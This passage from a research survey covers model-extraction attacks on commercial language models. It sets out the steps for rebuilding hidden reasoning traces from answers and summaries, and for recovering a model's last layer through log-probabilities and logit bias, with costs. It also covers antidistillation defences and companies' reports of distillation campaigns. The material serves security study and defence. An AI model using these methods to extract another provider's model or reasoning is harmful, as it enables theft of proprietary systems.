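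The gap is smaller on easy tasks. *Back in Black* (2021) collects published results for handwritten digits, in which a label-only attack called RayS needed 107 queries on average and a score-based attack called ZO-NGD needed 131. RayS could change each pixel three times as much as ZO-NGD could, so these results don't mean that labels are as useful as scores. Among attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer, two label-only attacks took 5,000 queries and a score-based attack took 3,667, again with different limits on the changes.

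*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 label-only and score-based attacks under the same conditions. It found that label-only attacks became more successful and needed fewer queries between 2017 and 2022. The best attack of each kind used a substitute model, which the attacker can study freely, to choose which changes to try on the target.

Some attackers try to fool the target without querying it. They alter a picture until it fools a substitute model and hope it fools the target too. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the best combination of two such methods succeeded 78.5% of the time, averaged across the targets. The substitutes and targets had learned to recognise the same ImageNet classes, which probably helped. Copies made by extraction are less dependable substitutes. Pictures that fooled the copy usually fooled the target in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but rarely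 did in Oliynyk and colleagues' tests.

Withholding scores therefore helps most against adversarial examples, where it can multiply the number of queries needed for each one by about a hundred. It cuts exact recovery of hidden prompts by roughly half or more, but it does little to protect fine-tuning data and least against membership inference. It helps much less against adversarial examples if the attacker has a good substitute for the target, such as a similar model that anyone can download.

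## Experiments on hiding a language model's reasoning

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and is worth far more to a competitor than a hidden prompt, which may be only a paragraph long. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore return a final answer and at most a summary of the trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, explains that traces are especially valuable for training another model because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

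Reasoning traces are useful to an attacker because supervised fine-tuning trains the student to predict each token of the teacher's text from the question and the tokens before it. If the text includes the reasoning steps, the student practises each of them instead of only predicting the answer directly from the question. The value of the defence depends on how much worse a student learns when the provider removes the steps but leaves the answer and a summary.

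Hiding a model's reasoning trace doesn't protect reasoning that customers ask for. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes attackers who ask a powerful model to grade other models' answers and explain its whole method, including how it spots errors and weighs different factors. That explanation is the answer itself, so the provider could withhold it only by refusing the task.

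### Rebuilding traces from answers and summaries

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, studied an attacker who writes substitutes for the hidden traces. The attacker can send questions to the target but sees only its answers and, in some tests, its summaries. The attacker also has a surrogate, which is a model with visible traces and is usually weaker than the target. The substitutes don't have to match what the target really wrote, as long as they fit its answers and make good training data. The attack works as follows:

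1. Send 10,000 public questions to the surrogate and save its traces and answers.
2. Use another model to shorten each trace into a summary that resembles the target's summaries.
3. Train an "inversion model" to do the reverse, writing a full trace from a question, an answer and a summary.
4. Send 10,000 different questions to the target and run the inversion model on its replies.
5. Fine-tune the student on the synthesised traces and the target's answers.

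Suppose a summary mentions setting up a proportion and solving the equations. The inversion model was trained on many surrogate traces in which a phrase like that stood for several lines of algebra, so it can write similar lines for the new problem.

Zhang and colleagues first attacked DeepSeek-R1, an open model, because its traces are visible, so they could compare the synthesised traces with the originals. The surrogate was a small relative of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. The synthesised traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for R1's own, and scored 52.8 out of 100 for token overlap with the originals. When they simply asked a general-purpose model to write the traces, it produced about 1,000 tokens and scored 35.4.

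They then fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used five kinds of training data: the target's answers, its answers and summaries, the surrogate's traces, synthesised traces, and the target's real traces. The table gives the students' accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. For synthesised traces, it gives results with and without the help of summaries.

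| What the student learned from (target: R1) | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| The small surrogate's traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Traces synthesised from answers alone | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
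| Traces synthesised from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Hiding the traces hinders an attacker who trains only on what the provider returns. Student models trained on answers and summaries scored 6 to 20 points lower than those trained on the real traces. Training on synthesised traces nearly closed the gap for Qwen on MATH500 and for Llama on JEEBench, but left gaps of 9 and 7 points for the other two pairings of model and benchmark.

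Summaries helped the attacker considerably. When the attacker had none, students trained on the synthesised traces scored 5 to 8 points lower, which was little better than before fine-tuning or even worse. A provider that returned no summary would therefore have gained some protection against this attacker. The summaries made less difference when the inversion model had learned from R1's own traces, but an attacker who had those wouldn't need to synthesise any.

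Qwen's results on MATH500 are hard to interpret because fine-tuning on R1's answers lowered its score by 10 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised it for this benchmark. Fine-tuning on the synthesised traces avoided this drop but produced almost no gain, so Qwen's improvement on JEEBench is better evidence that the attack transfers reasoning ability.

### The attack on GPT-5.4 mini

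Zhang and colleagues next attacked GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI with hidden reasoning traces. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.28. They tried the attack with the small surrogate and with R1 itself as the surrogate.

| What the student learned from (target: GPT-5.4 mini) | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
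| No fine-tuning | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| The target's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| The target's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Synthesised traces, small surrogate | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| Synthesised traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| R1's real traces, without the target | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after fine-tuning on synthesised traces and 16.4% after fine-tuning on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. That 36-point difference overstates the attacker's gain, because Llama scored 42.1% before any fine-tuning. The synthesised traces raised its score by about 10 points, while the answers and summaries lowered it by about 26.

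Llama probably kept its mathematical ability despite the fall in its score. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which a student model learned to work in whichever of two modes its instructions named. Its scores dropped only in the mode tied to the fine-tuning text. Llama may likewise have picked up a terse style that stopped it from working problems through. If so, its low score is a poor measure of how much protection the summaries gave.

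R1 is also too good a surrogate for a convincing demonstration. It scores about as well as GPT-5.4 mini on both benchmarks (91.6% and 91.4% on MATH500), and Llama learned more from R1's real traces than from the synthesised ones. An attacker could have used those real traces without querying OpenAI. The small surrogate is a fairer test. Qwen scored 10 and 12 points higher on the two benchmarks when trained on the synthesised traces than when trained on the small surrogate's own traces. Llama scored 5.5 points higher on JEEBench and half a point lower on MATH500.

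The attack didn't improve Llama's programming ability. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, Llama scored 13.1% before fine-tuning and no more than 10.2% after fine-tuning on synthesised traces. Fine-tuning on R1's real traces also lowered Llama's score, to 9.8%, so imperfect synthesis can't be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the mathematical style of the traces and what the coding problems require.

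More queries helped in mathematics. Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500 after 5,000 queries, which was below its starting score, and 80.8% after 15,000. No one has tested whether much larger students would benefit in the same way, or whether the attack works against a target far stronger than any open model.

### OpenAI's comparison of students

Outsiders can't easily compare GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning traces with its summaries, but OpenAI has both for its own models. It therefore trained two copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that customers normally see, while the other had the teacher's exact traces. OpenAI wanted to know how much the traces added to the student's cyber capabilities, since a model that can find flaws in software may also help people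 exploit them.

After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both students with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, the student with the traces afterwards did better only at the highest computing budget tested, and the other student did better at lower budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes these as inference budgets, the computing power a trained model uses to answer questions.

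OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of offensive cyber capabilities. This is reasonable if attackers can match the highest budget, as a well-funded rival or government probably can. But neither news report gives any scores, the student's size, the amount of reinforcement learning or the number of training runs, so the student's lead at the highest budget could be large or due to chance. Outsiders also can't repeat the study without the hidden traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that one group tried to extract them from the live service.

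The length of the traces might explain why the budget mattered. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) used other models to shorten traces to 8.6–21.0% of their original length before training students on them, and the students' outputs became 3 to 19 times shorter. OpenAI's student with exact traces may likewise have learned from them to reason at length, which would help when the budget was large enough for it to finish and hurt when it wasn't.

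### How reinforcement learning narrows the gap

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should include this second stage of training because a capable attacker would use it. They trained a range of models on mathematics and found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone.

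Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the student sometimes finds one, and fine-tuning on rough traces can make that more likely. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success. If fine-tuning on a rough trace raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises to 56%. The student is still wrong 95% of the time, so a test at this point would make the attack look like a failure, but reinforcement learning is now much more likely to have a correct solution to strengthen.

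Javaheri and colleagues' attack is simpler than Zhang and colleagues'. They gave summaries and answers to a small model with no special training and asked it to expand them into full traces. They first tried this with an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. After fine-tuning, the student that learned from expanded summaries did worse than one that learned from the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students did essentially equally well on the harder problems, and both were clearly better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone.

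They repeated the attack on three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they also obtained full traces through a weakness that they reported to the companies. The students trained on expanded summaries again performed about as well as those trained on the full traces. They had no full traces from Gemini for comparison.

These results cover only mathematics and student models with at most 3 billion parameters. The main comparison also leaves out GSM8K, an easier set of problems on which students trained on expanded summaries sometimes lost more of their earlier ability.

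Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with OpenAI's because OpenAI trained its second student on the summaries as customers see them, whereas Zhang and colleagues first turned the summaries into new traces. In both studies, real traces usually had an advantage after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then reduced that advantage at OpenAI and removed it in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments. The remaining advantage at OpenAI's highest budget could come from the larger budget, the harder tasks or a difference between the students. Hiding traces therefore makes an attacker do more work, but there is little evidence yet that it limits what the student can eventually learn.

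### Altering the trace instead of hiding it

Hidden traces also deprive honest users of a way to check an answer. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to show the reasoning but make it bad training data. This is the text equivalent of output perturbation, and the best-known method, from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), resembles prediction poisoning. The provider keeps a small proxy student and estimates, for each possible next token, how much training on that token would harm the proxy's performance. It then changes the teacher's logits before choosing the token:

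adjusted logit = z_i + λ · h_i

Here z_i is the teacher's logit for token i, h_i is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength. In an invented example, the teacher is choosing between "so", "hence" and "otherwise", where "otherwise" would disrupt the argument. The logits are 2.0, 1.6 and −3.0, and the harm estimates are 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Strength λ | so | hence | otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
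| 0 | 59.6% | 40.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 39.9% | 59.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 97.3% | 2.7% |

At a strength of 1, the teacher mostly swaps one harmless word for another. At 10, it picks the wrong word about once in 37 such choices, which would ruin many long traces. Raising the strength therefore has a greater effect on the student but gives everyone worse answers.

Javaheri and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy using a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion. Their three settings lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Students fine-tuned on the altered traces performed worse. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered traces, and did better than one trained without any traces. Only the strongest setting caused lasting harm, which Javaheri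 and colleagues attribute to the teacher having become very bad. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

Later methods try to protect the teacher's answers by rewriting the trace after the teacher has finished. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) targets self-talk, the "wait, let me check" passages that carry little reasoning but are hard for a student to predict. The method also moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the steps that support them. A human reader can still follow the argument, but a student learns to state a result before working it out. Human judges and similarity measures indicated that the rewritten traces kept the original information.

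*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the traces, and reports that the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the student's accuracy fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens in each trace had much less effect. The fall in accuracy to near guessing could be the same kind of damage that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries did to Llama, and further training might repair it.

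The teacher's accuracy doesn't fully measure how much a defence harms users. A trace can end in the right answer and still be unpleasant or confusing to read, so *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls for tests of fluency and usability as well. Clumsy wording can also alert an attacker to the defence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to avoid this by changing only a few influential parts of each trace, in ways that are hard to detect.

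An attacker who detects the changes can respond in several ways, such as choosing training examples more carefully. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model a student that gives more weight to the most valuable examples, and use it to evaluate defences that must keep the teacher useful. The attacker can also paraphrase the traces. Javaheri and colleagues expect this to work because rewording often destroys text watermarks, which rely on similarly subtle patterns.

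Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker can also discard the altered trace and synthesise a new one from the final answer. Altering the traces but leaving the answers correct therefore can't protect a provider more than showing only the answers, and the same limit applies to falsified scores that keep the top label. Showing only the answers gave substantial protection in the test against R1, which used a weak surrogate and no summaries. But in the test against GPT-5.4 mini, with R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's score on JEEBench still rose from 28.3% to 41.6% without any summaries.

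## Tests of token probabilities on commercial language-model services

In early 2024, two research groups independently found how to calculate part of a commercial language model from the token probabilities its interface returned. OpenAI changed its interface after one of the groups disclosed the attack, and this is the clearest case of a company restricting outputs because of a demonstrated attack. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on OpenAI's live models with the company's permission. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same idea to estimate the size of one of those models.

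### Why a few thousand prompts reveal the last layer

The short list of internal numbers from which a language model computes its logits is called the hidden vector, and its length is the model's hidden size. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the results are the logits:

z = W·h

Here h is the hidden vector, W is the matrix and z is the list of logits. Meta's early Llama models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden sizes of 4,096 to 8,192. Each list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of W.

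Suppose an invented model has five tokens and a hidden size of two:

| Token | Row of W | Logits for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

An attacker who receives all the logits sees the last three columns but not W or h. For every token, the logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1 minus the logit for prompt 2. The logits for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, so the attacker concludes that the hidden size is two. If the hidden size were three, the logits for prompt 3 would almost certainly not be a weighted sum of the other two.

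The first two lists also give the attacker a version of W. They assign (1, 3) to A, (2, 1) to B and (4, 7) to D, so D's row equals B's row plus twice A's, as in the real matrix. The attacker's numbers differ from the real ones by a linear transformation, which mixes the two columns in the same way for every token. Carlini and colleagues proved that querying a typical language model cannot completely remove this ambiguity, because changes to the earlier layers could cancel out a change to W.

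Real logits contain small rounding errors, so a new list never exactly matches a mixture of earlier ones. The attacker therefore collects more lists than the likely hidden size and uses the standard method of singular value decomposition to measure how much they vary in each independent direction. Counting the directions before the variation drops sharply gives an estimate of the hidden size. On five of six open models, this estimate was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and Carlini and colleagues found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Storing the weights of Llama 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 did not change the result, although low precision is a serious obstacle to the exact attacks on ReLU networks.

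### Why log-probabilities and logit bias reveal more together

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, out of about 100,000. It also let customers set a logit bias between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens at once, for example to ban a word or force the model to choose from a short list.

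The log-probabilities alone cover only the top five tokens. An attacker with only the logit bias needs the slow search that Morris and colleagues used to find hidden probabilities. An attacker with both features can raise any token into the top five and read its log-probability directly.

Suppose the five-token model returns log-probabilities for only the top two tokens. For prompt 1, D is the most likely token, with a logit of 4, and E is not in the top two. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to E's logit, which raises it from −1 to 9. The service now returns −0.010 for E and −5.010 for D, so E's biased logit is 5 above D's. Subtracting the bias of 10 puts E's original logit 5 below D's, which matches the true values of −1 and 4.

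When the service shows five tokens per query, the attacker keeps the top token as a reference and reads the other four. Covering 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer, because the attacker needs to cover only slightly more tokens than the hidden size. The attacker never learns the constant common to all the logits for a prompt, but subtracting each list's average from its entries preserves the pattern in the table.

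### What the attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they had advance permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not run) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate, not run) |
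| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate, not run) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right and helped check the recovered layers of ada and babbage against the real weights. After allowing for the unknown linear transformation, the typical error was below 0.0007. By comparison, a random matrix misses the weights of comparable open models by about 0.02. The detailed results show that Carlini and colleagues did not run the attack on the layer for the other three models, in order to protect the weights, although they write at one point that it worked on all five. They deleted the data, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models.

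Few claims about extraction have such good evidence, because the owner of the models checked the answers. Finlayson and colleagues had no such check. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the variation dropped between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They still estimated a hidden size of 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted replies would inflate the count. They inferred that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters.

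That estimate is much weaker. About one reply in twelve would have to be corrupt to explain the excess, and OpenAI confirmed a hidden size of 1,536 for babbage-002, which isn't a power of two.

Finlayson and colleagues also found a way to use fewer queries on later prompts. In the five-token model, an attacker who has the lists for prompts 1 and 2 needs only two logits from a new prompt to calculate the other three. If A is −1 and B is 3, the only mixture of the lists that fits is twice the first minus the second, which gives the logits of C, D and E. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that this cuts the queries for each new prompt from 20,000 to about 800. One person could collect the initial lists, which is the expensive step, and publish them for everyone else to use.

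### Defences the researchers considered

Both groups conclude that removing logit bias would stop the attack. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full list of probabilities without it. But customers would lose a useful control, so Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. The provider would still need to limit the length of that list or calculate the log-probabilities before removing the forbidden tokens. Otherwise, a customer could keep banning the top tokens and reading the log-probabilities of the next ones.

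Limiting the size of the bias doesn't prevent extraction. Carlini and colleagues designed an attack for an interface that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5 and a hidden token has 0.01. Lowering the hidden token's logit by 1 cuts its weight to 0.0037, and the top token's probability rises to 0.5032. An attacker can calculate the hidden probability from that rise, although less precisely than with the main attack.

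A provider could instead allow either feature but not both in the same query. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with the echo setting. Together, the two had let customers read the probabilities for every token of their own prompt.

Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate, but it also makes the output less useful. Carlini and colleagues describe their experiments with noise as preliminary. They used noise that stays the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt, since an attacker could average away noise that changes. Finlayson and colleagues encountered accidental noise that did change. OpenAI's service gave slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They left two tokens unbiased in each query and used the gap between them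 to identify which version had answered. With four versions in use, the attack would need about 133,000 queries per prompt instead of 25,000, but it would still work.

The remaining options change the model itself. A provider can remove the low-rank pattern by putting a wider layer and a nonlinear step before the logits, but this makes the model slower. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that avoid the pattern, but using one would require training a new model. An easier option is to add false dimensions after training and feed random noise into them, which misleads an attacker about the model's hidden size but doesn't prevent the attack. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, which then appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768.

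### What OpenAI and Google changed, and what it cost attackers

OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. Customers can still use the bias to steer the text, but not to choose which log-probabilities they see. Users on OpenAI's developer forum noticed the change at the beginning of March 2024, and one of them dates it to 3 March in *Logit_bias does not work now*. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another reports that OpenAI had meanwhile begun offering log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, up from five. Google also changed its interface, according to Carlini and colleagues, who don't describe how.

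The change stopped the cheapest attack but left the one that uses only the bias. Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each method needs to recover one logit:

| What the attacker can use | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, any bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Bias only, searching one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
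| Bias only, searching many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The last method is better than the third because it extracts more information from each reply. If the attacker biases one token, the reply shows only whether the model returned that token, which is at most one bit. If the attacker biases 300 tokens so that each is about equally likely to be returned, the reply provides about eight bits.

By this measure, OpenAI's change made the attack about 15 times as expensive. Carlini and colleagues put the increase at about ten times. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that any attack using only the bias needs about three queries per logit for this precision, so attackers who start from nothing can't improve much on the last row. At ten to 15 times the price, extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost roughly $20,000 to $30,000 instead of $2,000, which a rival company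 could easily afford. The number of queries would be a bigger obstacle. It would rise from up to 400 million to several billion, and a provider would probably notice that.

Later work suggests that logit bias can reveal even more than researchers assumed in these attacks. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding in floating-point arithmetic to recover the constant common to all the logits, which the probabilities don't reveal. They tested this on open models and the software that serves them, not on a commercial service.

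### What services return now

OpenAI still lists both features in its interface reference, *Create chat completion*, but warns that support varies between models, especially among newer reasoning models. That warning covers most of the company's recent products. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the service's error message as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

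GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have been a partial exception. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that both returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the answer also had to be in a fixed data format. The exception doesn't extend to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), customers can't switch off Astra's reasoning, and the model doesn't support log-probabilities or custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens.

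The temperature restriction hinders attacks that use only the bias, because they need the model to pick the top token every time. If it picks at random, the attacker must repeat each query to find out which token is most likely. Reasoning makes this even harder, because the model may write a different trace each time and so reach the answer with different logits.

Older models without reasoning have given users more access to token probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano worked. But OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as that model's shutdown date, and it plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in January 2027. Token probabilities are therefore disappearing from OpenAI's service as it replaces its models. OpenAI's changelog doesn't explain why Astra lacks them, so their disappearance may have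 little to do with extraction.

There is less evidence about Google. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request for log-probabilities from Gemini had failed. The reply was that Gemini didn't yet support them through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. The thread doesn't establish what Gemini returns through Google's own interface.

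### What the restriction leaves exposed

The last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B it contains 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers aren't linear. They also see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, beyond revealing the model's hidden size and perhaps helping other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues agree that knowing the hidden size wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

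A competitor who wants a working copy would instead train on the model's text output, as in the previous section's experiments, and OpenAI's change did not hinder that. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs are more dangerous than distillation through ordinary access.

The remaining probabilities can leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits, about as many as a typical interface exposes, were enough to predict, better than chance, many attributes that the query hadn't asked about. Withholding all probabilities would therefore have some privacy benefit.

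### Who loses the probabilities

Researchers use token probabilities to check a model's calibration, such as whether it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. On a multiple-choice question, they need the probability of every option. Before March 2024, they could add the same large bias to A, B, C and D so that the service returned all four probabilities. The user who dated OpenAI's change had relied on this method to track specific tokens. Researchers can now get all four probabilities only if every option is among the top 20 tokens.

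Developers also use token probabilities to decide when to trust an answer. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted them as a cheap confidence signal for sorting text into categories. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another developer asked for the probabilities of labels such as "Art" and "Sports", and a reply suggested that OpenAI prevents this to stop people from stealing its models. After GPT-5 appeared without log-probabilities, a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* asked for other ways to measure confidence.

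One substitute for token probabilities is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability of an answer is 10%, 100 replies give an estimate with a typical error of three percentage points. The customer pays for 100 replies instead of one, including a trace in each reply if the model is a reasoning model. With such a model, the estimate has the advantage of reflecting the different conclusions that different traces reach, whereas the probability measured after a single trace would often be close to 100% for that trace's conclusion.

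Removing logit bias would affect other work. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes how to adapt a model by learning a fixed set of biases, without access to the model's weights.

Restricting token probabilities also takes a tool away from outside auditors. The mixtures a model can produce act as a signature, because even a small change to the last layer alters them. Finlayson and colleagues used this signature to distinguish successive versions of a small open model during training. A customer could use it to detect that a provider has quietly retrained a model or is reselling an open model in breach of its licence. If the probabilities change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. Finlayson and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the harm to providers,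 and they recommend no change to interfaces.

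## What AI companies report from extraction campaigns

Most evidence about real extraction campaigns comes from the companies whose models were targeted. Only they can see the accounts, payments and queries, so they can observe things that no experiment could show. But outsiders usually can't check their findings, and the companies have reasons to make the problem look serious. Anthropic, for example, argues that extraction by Chinese companies strengthens the case for restricting exports of AI chips.

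### Thousands of accounts, each with ordinary traffic

In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google called the campaign theft of intellectual property. At about the same time, OpenAI warned US lawmakers about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's complaint of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies.

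Anthropic then reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It says three Chinese developers generated over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even the smallest of these campaigns collected 15 times as many replies as Zhang and colleagues did in their attack on GPT-5.4 mini.

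The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could send. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing, and variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times. The developers behind the campaigns bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

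Anthropic says it identified each developer with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

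Evidence of this kind can be strong, but Anthropic described it without publishing the records, so outsiders can't rule out that some of the traffic came from a proxy service's other customers. The counts also don't show how many of the replies the developers used for training, or how much their models improved.

### Larger campaigns from March to July

By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes counts for five of them:

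| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Extraction may have grown more slowly than that, because the two totals cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

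At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, well below the 1,440 allowed by OWASP's example limit of one query a minute. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. A per-account limit therefore does little to stop an attacker who can get thousands of accounts.

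Some of the requests came from real users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of programming tools, and that Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude.

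A provider can hardly recognise such requests by their content, because they are real questions from real users. The requests also contained those users' names, company documents and working passwords. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek's customers, and probably Moonshot's, didn't know their requests were going to another company.

### Attempts to recover hidden reasoning

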